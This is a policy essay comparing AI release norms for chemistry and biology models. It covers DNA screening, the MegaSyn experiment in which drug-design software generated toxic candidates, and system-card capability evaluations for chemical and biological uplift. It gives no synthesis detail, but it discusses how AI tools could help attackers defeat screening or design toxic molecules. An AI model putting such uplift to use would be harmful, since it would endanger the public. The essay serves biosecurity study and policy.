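DNA synthesis screening clearly influenced biology's AI release norms. Signatories of the protein-design pledge commit to buying DNA from companies that screen and to helping improve screening. DNA companies, software makers and biosecurity researchers had also been arguing about thresholds and false alarms for about fifteen years before protein-design models became powerful. They knew one another, and some later co-authored the Microsoft study.

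But some precautions that biology developers take do not depend on screening. Evo 2's developers would have had the same reason to leave viral sequences out of the training data if DNA companies did not screen orders. The Johns Hopkins centre praises a similar step by ESM3's developers, who compared versions of the model with and without the sensitive data to measure how much ability the filter removed. Chemists could run the same comparison on a chemical model without any screening of orders.

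There is also no sign that chemistry developers noticed the lack of screening and relaxed because of it. None of the checklist answers from chemistry papers mentions it. The lack of screening probably had a less direct effect than the argument usually implies, by giving chemists fewer occasions to discuss misuse.

### Why a chemical order reveals less

A DNA order describes the finished product. Even a fragment of a dangerous gene contains part of its sequence, which software can look for. Most chemical orders, by contrast, are for ingredients that can be used to make different products, so the supplier can't tell from the order what the buyer will make.

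The ingredients are often common chemicals used in medicines, plastics, pesticides and cleaning products, so it would be impractical for suppliers to question every buyer. A chemist can usually make a molecule in several ways from different starting materials, so no single purchase reveals the product. The chemist may also buy from several suppliers, each of whom sees only some of the purchases.

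Chemistry also lacks a code that indicates function as well as a DNA sequence does. Chemists can write a molecule's structure as a line of text, and software can quickly compare two such lines, but the result is hard to interpret. Related DNA sequences tend to have related functions, so resemblance is a useful, if imperfect, warning sign. With small molecules, a minor change can make a poison harmless, or the reverse. A screen that flagged only close matches would miss dangerous molecules, and a looser one would flag many medicines. The OPCW's advisers on AI say that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents may fall outside current controls.

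Mehta and Hopkins call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. In chemistry, a design becomes physical material through many purchases and laboratory steps.

### The nearest candidates

Three kinds of business could still do part of the job in chemistry. The table compares them with a DNA company.

| Business | What it can see | What it would miss |
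|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis company | The sequence and the customer | Pathogens that someone obtains without synthetic DNA |
| Contract synthesis firm | The molecule ordered and the customer | Anything the customer makes without the firm |
| Chemical supplier | The ingredients ordered and the customer | What the customer makes from them |
| Cloud laboratory | The instructions, materials and results | Work in any other laboratory |

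Contract synthesis firms make molecules to order, often for drug companies. They are the closest match to DNA synthesis companies, because the customer has to tell them what to make. A trained chemist then has to plan the work, so there is a fair chance that someone will notice a suspicious molecule even if it is on no list. In countries that license the most tightly controlled agents, a firm also needs permission to make one legally.

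The weakness is that customers don't need these firms the way most biologists need a DNA company, because chemistry laboratories can make small molecules themselves. Contract firms also work in many countries, promise their clients secrecy, and don't seem to have a shared public screening protocol like the one DNA companies wrote in 2009. They could write one, since DNA companies also had confidential customers, and one screening system, SecureDNA, now compares orders in encrypted form to keep the customer's design private.

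Chemical suppliers can screen customers as DNA synthesis companies do, even though they have no sequence to check. They can check whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the chemical and whether the quantity makes sense. Governments can also require sellers to report suspicious purchases, as the EU does for explosives precursors. Screening works best for a short list of ingredients with few household uses, and it does little when a real company orders a common chemical.

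Cloud laboratory providers can see the most of a customer's work, because their own machines carry out the experiment and record the results. The OPCW's group notes that someone who combines planning software with remote execution may never handle the chemicals or equipment, so officials who watch purchases see only part of the work. The group points to controls on who can log in, what jobs they submit and what records the provider keeps.

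An agreement among cloud laboratories looks feasible, since RAND counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025 and the DNA consortium began with five companies. But public information about these laboratories is limited, the number may grow, and some of the 15 may do little chemistry. An agreement would also affect only attackers who would otherwise use a cloud laboratory, and anyone planning a chemical attack has an obvious reason to avoid a service that logs everything.

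Benchtop DNA synthesisers posed a similar problem for biology, because they let customers make DNA without placing an order. The new US policy addresses this by putting the check inside the machine. Governments could ask the same of automated chemistry equipment, which is becoming cheaper and more modular. But the machine would still have to compare each job with something, and there is no good comparison for unlisted molecules.

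### Which way the missing checkpoint cuts

The two sides disagree partly because they have different safeguards in mind. Some safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with planning, make an attacker less likely to place an order. Others, such as restrictions on a tool that could disguise a dangerous order, protect the screening of orders.

Screening, like controls on materials, reduces the value of a chatbot's refusals because it would stop most of the people the refusals deter.

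A tool that defeats screening is different, because restricting it helps only where screening exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year try to obtain something dangerous and screening stops 180 of them. If an openly available design tool helped attackers get past screening, so that screening stopped only 140, the number getting through would rise from 20 to 60. Restricting the tool would prevent those 40 extra successes, but the same restriction would prevent none in a field without screening.

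The claim that model rules need a physical checkpoint holds for safeguards that protect one, so chemistry has little use for a copy of the Microsoft study. A model that proposes unlisted molecules could still weaken controls that depend on lists, but testing for that would require a different design. The claim that a missing checkpoint makes model limits more important holds for safeguards that withhold help directly, provided no other controls already serve the checkpoint's purpose. In chemistry, controls on materials partly serve it, which reduces the benefit of model limits without removing it.

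### If every DNA company screened its orders

The two positions also lead to different predictions about biology. If model rules are worthwhile only alongside a checkpoint, biologists should want more of them as screening spreads. If model rules substitute for a checkpoint, biologists should be able to relax them once every company screens.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers by 2030. Even if that target is met, nearly a fifth of providers might not screen both, so another target is that a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell which companies might let an order through.

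Most people who want universal screening also want limits on models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for a legal requirement to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of DNA companies, which the law would regulate, signed it too. NTI is pressing Congress for the same law and also published Carter and Butchello's proposal for managed access, under which the riskiest biological tools would have the tightest checks on users. None of them argues that one measure makes the other unnecessary, though they may think differently once screening is universal.

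Some limits would probably loosen and others tighten. Refusing to discuss how to order the DNA of a well-known virus would matter less if every company would reject the order, but restricting tools that could defeat the screening would matter more, because so much would depend on it. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the SecureDNA team similarly thinks that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

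Universal screening would also leave other routes open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*. Models that decline to help would therefore still be of some use in biology, even if screening were perfect.

If the lack of a checkpoint justifies releasing chemistry models openly, then biologists in the 1990s, before companies screened DNA orders, would have had no reason to withhold a dangerous model. They would have gained one only when screening added a second safeguard. Few people would say that about a model that could help start a pandemic. The opposite view, that a missing checkpoint calls for more caution, implies that biology's refusals on familiar pathogens should become easier to relax as screening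 improves. That is uncomfortable too, but it seems much easier to accept.

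## The view that chemistry lacked the people and institutions

On the fourth account, the gap exists mostly because chemists had fewer experienced people and institutions to turn to. Biologists had argued about dangerous research for decades before protein-design models arrived, so some of them were ready to write norms for the models, but chemists had no such group. A virologist who is unsure whether to publish a worrying result can ask journal editors, funders and advisory boards that have faced the question before, while a chemist who is unsure about posting a molecule generator online has hardly anyone to ask.

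Chemistry has larger institutions than biology, so the broad claim that it lacked people and institutions is wrong. The OPCW employs about 500 people, far more than the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, but they mostly work on carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Almost nobody, there or elsewhere, has the job of working out what a university chemist should do before releasing a model. The claim is much more plausible if limited to that job.

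### How biologists came to argue about publishing

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous they might be. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976.

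The Asilomar meeting dealt with accidents. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the scientists were deciding which experiments to do, not which results to publish. Later biologists took from it the idea that researchers could pause their work, discuss a risk among themselves and set terms for continuing.

Deliberate misuse became a major concern after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2003 the editors of several leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, announced that they would sometimes ask for changes to a paper or reject it if its possible harm outweighed its benefit. A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, then listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review beforehand, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. The government followed the advice of the Fink report, published in 2004, and set up the National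 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts.

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In December the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the methods. A month later, flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work, and the pause lasted a year. Officials tried to set up a way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, but couldn't do it in time. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both papers appeared in full.

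The people who wanted the papers held back lost that argument. But hundreds of biologists, editors and officials had spent months considering who should see a dangerous result. In 2025, Microsoft's team arranged roughly the same kind of controlled access for its protein data that officials had failed to arrange in 2012.

The US government also adopted its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" in March 2012. It required federal agencies to review work on 15 pathogens and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave universities with federal money a similar duty. A 2024 revision also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous biological agent. President Trump's May 2025 order, which also sent back the DNA screening framework, directed officials to replace the 2024 revision.

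By then every official and reviewer had lived through the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic also revived the debate over risky virology, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory.

Biologists have since tried to extend these arrangements to AI. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that plans to build risky biological models should go to an institutional review body and the funder before training begins, as plans for risky experiments would. The proposal takes most of its procedures from the dual-use research policy. Chemists who wanted a similar process would first have to design a review body.

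### A community that argues

Because of this history, Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops protein-design software, has a biosecurity fellow, Samuel Curtis. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues ran a roundtable, a workshop and a survey among protein designers within a few months, and drew on them in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (2024).

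The survey's respondents disagreed widely about whether security ever justifies restricting a protein-design tool, and most did not believe the reasons developers had given for doing so. Some suspected that Google DeepMind had commercial motives for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of genetic mutations. About half of the respondents had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. When asked how they evaluated biosecurity in their own work, some described checks on individual proteins, but none described testing a model.

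So a field can have the people, the meetings and the fellow and still release most of its tools without safeguards. That fits the low counts for biological tools, and it limits what the historical account can explain. Biology's institutions produced a few careful developers and a lively dispute, while there is little sign of a dispute in chemistry.

### Chemists' codes of ethics

Chemists have written about their responsibilities too, mostly in connection with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2005 the OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which sets the field's standards for names and measurements, held a workshop in Oxford on education and codes of conduct because they wanted more chemists to know what the treaty required of them. In 2015 chemists from more than 20 countries wrote The Hague Ethical Guidelines with the OPCW's support. In 2016 the American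 Chemical Society convened another international group in Kuala Lumpur, and that group wrote the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics.

None of these efforts produced advice on releasing a model. Under the Hague guidelines, chemists should protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and misuse. The guidelines don't extend this protection to data or software, and they encourage chemists to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. The Global Chemists' Code covers publishing, but its provisions there are about honesty and sharing knowledge. A chemist who posted the weights of a toxicity predictor online for anyone to download would not obviously break either code, and could quote both in support of sharing.

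The drafters were writing in 2015 and 2016, before most of today's molecular design models existed, so it would be unfair to blame them for this. Biology's policies from those years don't mention AI models either. But biologists addressed them in 2024 with the protein-design pledge, and no chemical society seems to have written an equivalent.

Secrecy may be part of the reason. Governments did much of the twentieth century's most dangerous chemistry in their own laboratories and classified it, so academic chemists rarely had to decide whether to publish it. The H5N1 teams, by contrast, worked at universities with public health funding and expected to publish. Biologists got into the habit of debating publication because their dangerous results kept reaching journals.

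### Counting the money

Coefficient Giving, a large American funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, pays for much of the work on catastrophic biological risks. It had made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, an average of nearly $2 million each, according to a copy of its biosecurity page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records one of the larger grants, $4 million over three years to an organisation that develops technology and policy against catastrophic pandemics. The funder has also supported the Johns Hopkins centre, NTI's biosecurity programme and Epoch AI, so it has helped pay for much of the evidence about release norms in biology.

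There is no comparable total for chemistry. The nearest match among private foundations is the Ploughshares Fund, which works mainly on nuclear weapons. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Ploughshares Fund* quotes the foundation's description of its grants, which include securing dangerous chemicals and strengthening the agreements that outlaw chemical weapons, but gives no amounts. The total for chemistry is unlikely to be large, because all peace and security work receives a small share of foundation money. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group found that this work, which covers 24 issue areas from nuclear policy to peacebuilding, received 1.2% of nearly $33 billion in foundation grants, or about $400 million.

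These figures don't measure the same thing. The $260 million is one funder's running total for a programme with "biosecurity" in its name, and it includes work unrelated to AI, such as vaccines and disease detection. The chemical side has no equivalently named programme, so any grants for it would be scattered under arms control, AI safety or general support, where a search by programme name would miss them. Some money covers both fields. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) mentions an AI Safety Fund that supports research on how language models interact with specialised chemical and biological models.

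Including government spending would also change the comparison. The Pentagon's joint programme for chemical and biological defence costs more than a billion dollars a year, many times the OPCW's budget. But governments mostly pay for protective equipment, inspections and the destruction of weapons. Think tanks and university centres do most of the drafting of release norms and most of the work of pressing developers to follow them, and private funders have given them far more for biology than for chemistry. It seems clear that biology has the larger share of this funding, though nobody can reliably say by what ratio.

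### Chemistry inside "chem-bio"

Chemistry has so few specialists of its own that AI policy tends to group it with biology. For example, NIST's notice *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (October 2024) asked the public, on behalf of the US AI Safety Institute, how to test such models and limit their misuse. It defined them as models that help to analyse, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions.

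The definition treats the fields equally, but the rest of the notice focuses on biology. AISI told respondents that their answers might inform its "overall approach to biosecurity evaluations and mitigations", and the email address for questions began with "aisibio". The precedents in the notice are the dual-use research policy, the protein-design pledge and DNA synthesis screening, all from biology. The notice does not mention the Chemical Weapons Convention.

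The published responses of six organisations give some idea of how people read it. If discussing chemistry in its own right means describing a risk, test or safeguard specific to chemical models, one of the six responses does so, but only just.

*Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), written by EBRC's engineering biologists, pointed out that a danger threshold written for protein models might not suit small-molecule models. It suggested that chemists, biologists and AI researchers meet periodically to list hazards, and that the institute send speakers to chemistry conferences as well as biology ones. It still described the overall problem as biosecurity.

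The other five say less.

- The Johns Hopkins centre limited its recommendations to biological models.
- Curtis and colleagues included tools that design small molecules in the scope of their comments, but all their examples of developers taking precautions come from biology. The chemistry projects they cite are attempts to standardise how people measure the performance of drug-discovery models.
- The Frontier Model Forum drew its answers from its AI-Bio workstream and wrote mainly about "biological threat creation".
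- Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, name chemical toxicity data alongside pathogen genomes as having fairly obvious dual-use potential. But when they explain why it is hard to decide what to test chem-bio models for, the reason they give is that biological risk is hard to define.
- CAIP's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) asks for compulsory evaluations and perhaps licences for some chem-bio models. It also wants cloud laboratories to screen customers and orders, which could catch chemical work, but the accompanying proposal is for companies that synthesise genes.

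Six responses are a small sample, and most of these organisations specialise in biology or in AI generally. A chemical society may have replied without putting its answer online. The notice was also about biosecurity evaluations, so people who work on biosecurity were the most likely to respond.

Chemistry was still grouped with biology in January 2025, when NIST's revised draft guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models covered chemical and biological misuse in a single appendix. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) asked the institute to better describe the risks of specialised chemical and biological design tools.

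Grouping chemistry with biology as "chem-bio" brought it under the AI companies' stronger protections. A separate chemical category with nobody to staff it might have received no protections. But the grouping can also make a policy look complete when an expert has examined only its biological half.

### The case for testing chemistry separately

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) makes the best-known argument against treating pandemic risk as a proxy for all other risks. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so neither is a chemist defending their own field. They think AI companies and their advisers have concentrated on one scenario, a lone attacker who uses a chatbot to make a virus, and have neglected other weapons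 and the threat from states and organised groups.

Their main point is that making and using a chemical weapon involves different steps from making and releasing a virus, so a model's score on one set of tasks doesn't reliably predict its score on the other. They complain that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no such detail about chemical or explosive attacks. They think companies can't fix this alone, because companies lack classified intelligence about who is seeking which weapons, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which security-cleared staff from companies and governments work together.

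How far this holds depends on the kind of model. General-purpose models that improve at biology usually improve at chemistry too, because both draw on reading, reasoning and planning. A biological test may therefore give an early, rough warning about chemistry, but it can't show which chemical tasks the model has mastered. Biological tests are no proxy for specialised tools, because testing a protein model reveals nothing about a synthesis planner.

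Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who tries a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a system that reacts only to pandemic threats would miss an early sign. This is more speculative, and Aum Shinrikyo worked in the opposite order, starting with biological weapons and having more success with chemical ones. But the cult's history supports the weaker claim that the same people may pursue both kinds of weapon, so evidence of one programme is a reason to look for the other.

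A chemist who works on testing AI models made a related argument online in 2026. Whenever the chemist mentioned an interest in chemical safety tests, people assumed they were biological ones. The chemist accepted that the two fields share laboratory techniques and much of the testing software, and wanted to keep "chem-bio" as an umbrella term, but objected to letting biologists design all the tests under it. Biologists can often organise a test around a named pathogen or toxin, but a chemical hazard depends on much more than the identity of the substance. A model could therefore fail a quiz on 500 dangerous chemicals and still be good at the practical problem-solving that matters, or the reverse. The chemist wanted tests of what a model enables somebody to do, and a shared place for the few people who work on this.

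One reader replied with the scale argument, that no chemical attack seemed comparable to an engineered pandemic. The chemist conceded that chemicals don't multiply, but said the original argument didn't depend on equal worst cases, because AI models' chemical abilities could still go unmeasured if everybody treated chemistry as a branch of biology. Another reader worried more about targeted poisonings, and thought past chemical terrorists had failed largely because of poor ideas and practical laboratory problems, which AI could help with.

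Both arguments are mostly about how to test general-purpose models, and neither includes a rule for releasing specialised chemistry tools. They bear on release norms indirectly, because a developer can test a chemistry model before publishing it only if someone has written a test.

### Neglected, or judged not to matter?

The reader who raised pandemics gave the main alternative to the historical account. Perhaps few people work on AI and chemical security because those who looked at the risk decided it was small. The shortage of people would then be a result of that judgement, not an independent cause of the weak norms.

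The timing suggests that chemistry's publication habits come from the kind of institution it built, and that a low estimate of the risk from chemical weapons played little part. If a low estimate had kept chemists from developing publication norms, it should have come first. But governments considered chemical weapons a very serious danger while biologists were forming their own habits. Iraq used them for much of the 1980s, countries finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Chemists and diplomats took the risk seriously and responded by building a system of inspections, which did not cover academic publishing.

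More recent events support the same view. The MegaSyn warning came from drug-discovery researchers in 2022, so chemistry was alerted before most of biology's AI norms existed. Yet it was protein designers, not chemists, who had a pledge two years later. Warnings seem to lead to norms only if someone has the time and standing to organise a response.

Funders' stated reasons give more support to the rival account, which emphasizes the scale of possible harm. Coefficient Giving said in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals that advances in AI and biotechnology may increase existential risk, partly by lowering the barriers to novel biological weapons. A funder focused on existential risk will almost always prioritize pandemics over nerve agents. Scale therefore explains a good part of why biosecurity grew so quickly in the past decade, but it doesn't explain the debates at Asilomar or over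 the Fink report, which came before this funder existed.

The funder's judgement is also only about where the next million dollars would do the most good. A funder can leave chemistry out for that reason without believing that chemistry models need no precautions. If specialists had examined those models and found them safe, they would probably have written assessments that developers could cite, but the one-line checklist answers cite nothing. Although the lack of citations is weak evidence, it suggests neglect more than a considered judgement that the models are safe.

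In cybersecurity, researchers who find a software flaw normally warn the manufacturer and wait for a fix before publishing, even though most flaws kill nobody. They developed this norm because companies, researchers and government response teams dealt with one another constantly and had reasons to agree on a procedure. A field evidently doesn't need a pandemic-sized threat to adopt a release norm, but it does seem to need regular contact among the people involved.

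A funder could test this more directly and cheaply by paying for a chemical security fellow, like the biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons, at each of two or three groups that develop widely used chemistry software, then comparing their releases with those of similar groups over a few years. If the groups with fellows started assessing their models and the others didn't, the shortage of people was probably holding chemistry back. If the fellows studied the tools and concluded that ordinary open release was fine, their work would provide the written assessment that the rival account now lacks. FutureHouse and the Coscientist team, which have ties to biosecurity, are slight evidence for the first result, but those researchers may have been unusually cautious to begin with.

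The historical account, that chemistry lacked the people and institutions, is probably the best single explanation of why nobody wrote release norms for the field, and the difference in scale probably explains much of why the money went elsewhere. On its own, though, the historical account does not justify the lack of norms.

The shortage is a practical reason to delay writing the rules, but only until some chemists have been recruited to help. Rules that biologists wrote for chemistry without chemists' help might block harmless drug research and miss the tools that matter. Rosetta's survey also suggests that researchers who distrust the reasons for one restriction become harder to persuade about the next.

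## Does AI add as much danger in chemistry as in biology?

People who defend chemistry's open releases and people who want to restrict them disagree first about how much a new model would help a poisoner who already has the internet and a university library. A chemist whose funder wants a model's weights kept private can fairly ask this question.

The danger AI adds depends on how much it helps an attacker and how much harm a successful attack would do. Biological attacks could do more harm, so if AI helped attackers equally in both fields, it would add less danger in chemistry. But the help may well not be equal. AI could help less in chemistry, because the main weapons are old and well documented, or more, because more people can manage the practical work than in biology.

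### The MegaSyn experiment

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a closed conference. The company uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, and the organisers wanted to hear how somebody might misuse such software.

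The researchers later admitted that they had never thought about this, because they worked with computers rather than dangerous substances. But they were closer to the subject than most drug designers. Slides from *The Dark Side of AI* (Ekins, 2024) show that the company already had a project on pesticides and nerve agents, funded by the Pentagon agency that Rebecca Hersman later ran. About two weeks before the conference, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to ask for ideas.

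They used MegaSyn, the company's drug-design program, to design toxic molecules instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, these included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. Urbina found it "a little surreal" how much the process resembled a normal day's work.

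The two men stopped there, without using the computer to narrow down the list or making or testing any of the molecules. They later pointed out that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist who had no part in the work, told Scientific American that the two were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat.

Two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, joined them to write a commentary that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2022. Within about three months the team had briefed the White House, the Australia Group and an OPCW workshop. In July 2024 Ekins spoke at a seminar run by the US agency that had administered the chemical security programme CFATS until Congress let the programme lapse a year earlier.

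By then Ekins was reporting that the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules already covered all the compounds under a broad entry for precursors, a fact missing from the early headlines. So the experiment did not show that AI had found a way around the treaty's lists, although a single run can't rule out that a model someday will.

### What became of the authors' proposals

In the 2022 commentary, the authors promised restrictions on MegaSyn itself and suggested a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules for harmful purposes. They later made ten recommendations for the field. The table combines the two that concern training.

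| Proposal | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Learn from The Hague Ethical Guidelines | The guidelines still protect chemicals and equipment, with no advice on models |
| Get advice from AI ethics institutes and other experts | Chemistry still seems to have no standing panel for developers to consult |
| Train computing students and company scientists to recognise dual use | Nobody seems to keep figures on this |
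| Keep a human in the loop | Self-driving laboratories now choose some experiments themselves |
| Put users on a waiting list | REINVENT 4, AiZynthFinder and Chemprop have no check on who downloads them |
| Offer models through an API, so that users send queries to the developer's server | Normal for large general-purpose models, uncommon for chemical tools |
| Train models on encrypted data | Ten drug companies tried a related method in a European project, to protect trade secrets |
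| Disclose possible misuse in papers | *Assay2Mol* does so, while several other papers deny any risk |
| Regulate the software and limit access to it | No country seems to license chemical design tools |

The hotline doesn't seem to exist either. The general-purpose companies adopted APIs for their own reasons, and OpenAI had used an API and a waiting list for its language model GPT-3 before the MegaSyn experiment. Specialised chemistry developers have adopted few, if any, proposals as a group.

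An API can also make a tool easier to use. In his 2024 slides, Ekins showed how a language model could turn a plain English request into a query for MegaSyn. The company would be able to see and refuse queries, but users would need less expertise to write them.

### What the critics said

A month after the commentary appeared, von Csefalvay (2022) called it an example of "trivial genius" in *A different shade of grey*. He accepted the demonstration, since anyone who designed drugs by computer already knew that the software could work in reverse, but he didn't accept that it justified regulation.

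His first objection was that the molecules' toxicity had only been predicted. Drug candidates that look excellent on a computer often turn out to do nothing, or to do something unexpected, and there is no reason why poisons should be different. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in 100 of MegaSyn's 40,000 candidates was really as toxic as predicted. Nobody could tell which 400 those were without making and testing the molecules. A group able to do that for hundreds of unfamiliar molecules could make a known agent far more easily.

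He also argued that designing a molecule isn't the same as making it. No model of the time could reliably tell whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make, and a weapon has to meet other practical requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure. Known agents are already lethal enough. A new nerve agent wouldn't defeat the existing antidotes, because they counteract the effect on the body, whichever molecule caused it.

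Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American something similar. Past programmes had repeatedly found that ideas that seemed possible in theory didn't work in practice, so she thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up an attacker's work.

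The objection that the molecule is hard to make has weakened since 2022, because synthesis-planning software has improved and AI agents can now operate it for people who couldn't before. The objection that nobody needs a new chemical agent is still strong for mass attacks, but von Csefalvay overstated it when he wrote that there had been almost nothing new in chemical agents for decades. Less than two years earlier, someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that wasn't on any list. The attacker evidently wanted a new agent, but was probably a state that didn't need MegaSyn.

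### The authors' reply

The four authors answered later in 2022 with a short piece that called the episode a teachable moment. As Ekins summarises their case, the famous earlier examples of dual-use research, such as the laboratory-made poliovirus and the altered H5N1 flu, all required someone to physically make something, whereas MegaSyn needed only a computer. The worrying step can therefore happen in an office that biosafety committees and weapons inspectors would not think to inspect.

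This is a good reason for developers to think about misuse before they publish, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. The comparison with poliovirus partly supports the critics, because the poliovirus team showed that its virus worked, while the MegaSyn team only showed that its software could generate a list of molecules.

The MegaSyn researchers didn't claim to have made a weapon, and they told Scientific American that they saw the work as a first step in drawing attention to the problem. But their experiment doesn't measure uplift, because they didn't compare MegaSyn with any alternative, such as a chemist using published literature. It shows that one early step takes little effort, but for known agents that step was never a serious obstacle.

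### What OpenAI tests

Most tests since then have been of general-purpose models, whose developers publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ten tests for the company's joint biological and chemical category, including two that OpenAI is retiring, and all ten are biological.

OpenAI says biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, so it puts biological tests first and uses them as indicators for the whole category. This is the scale argument, and no chemistry developer has stated it as plainly.

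Four of the tests cover the "High" level, which concerns help for novices. They focus on laboratory work, on the theory that hands-on skill is one of the main things a novice lacks.

| Test | Number of questions | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
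| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because Astra refuses some questions it could probably answer. This gives an upper limit on its ability. By this measure, Astra passes three of the four benchmarks, but it passes the tacit knowledge benchmark only because refusals count as correct. OpenAI treats the model as "High" as a precaution.

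Four newer tests cover the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert create a dangerous new threat. The model must predict, for example, how changes to a protein affect its function or how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Astra scored below the threshold on all four.

Using biology as a stand-in for chemistry errs on the side of caution at the lower level, because a model that does well in virology gets stronger protections for chemical questions too, whether or not it is good at chemistry. At the upper level, however, a model might become exceptionally good at designing small molecules while remaining mediocre at predicting how viruses evolve, and none of the four "Critical" tests would reveal it.

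### What other testers have found about chemistry

Anthropic did no chemical testing of its own on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it was prioritising biology. It has since added some. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test, all biological, but it also asked both biologists and chemical defence specialists to try to plan a catastrophe with the model's help.

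The specialists rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, judging it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The biologists' median was 2.

Taken at face value, the ratings show the median chemist getting more help than the median biologist, but three chemists are too few to establish that, especially when their ratings spanned almost the whole scale. They may have tried different scenarios or differed in how well they could get useful answers from the model. Still, the ratings make it hard to assume that a model's help with chemistry must be trivial.

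Anthropic's conclusions cover chemistry and biology together. In June 2026 it said that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was also less sure than with earlier models that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Nearly all the published tests behind such judgements are biological, so outsiders can't tell how far these conclusions apply to chemistry.

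Earlier evaluations show the same pattern. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested an OpenAI model in four areas: virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and "world class biology". By contrast, Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind has evaluated chemical, nuclear and radiological abilities as well as biological ones, and in 2025 the company used the chemistry questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice set. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses all four kinds of weapon under a single heading.

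The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on separate sets of biology and chemistry questions. At the end of 2025, it reported that models far outperformed people with doctorates in biology and were quickly catching up with those in chemistry. This is some evidence that models' knowledge of chemistry lagged slightly behind their knowledge of biology, but the questions cover general science, not weapons, and AI changes fast enough that the result may be out of date within a year.

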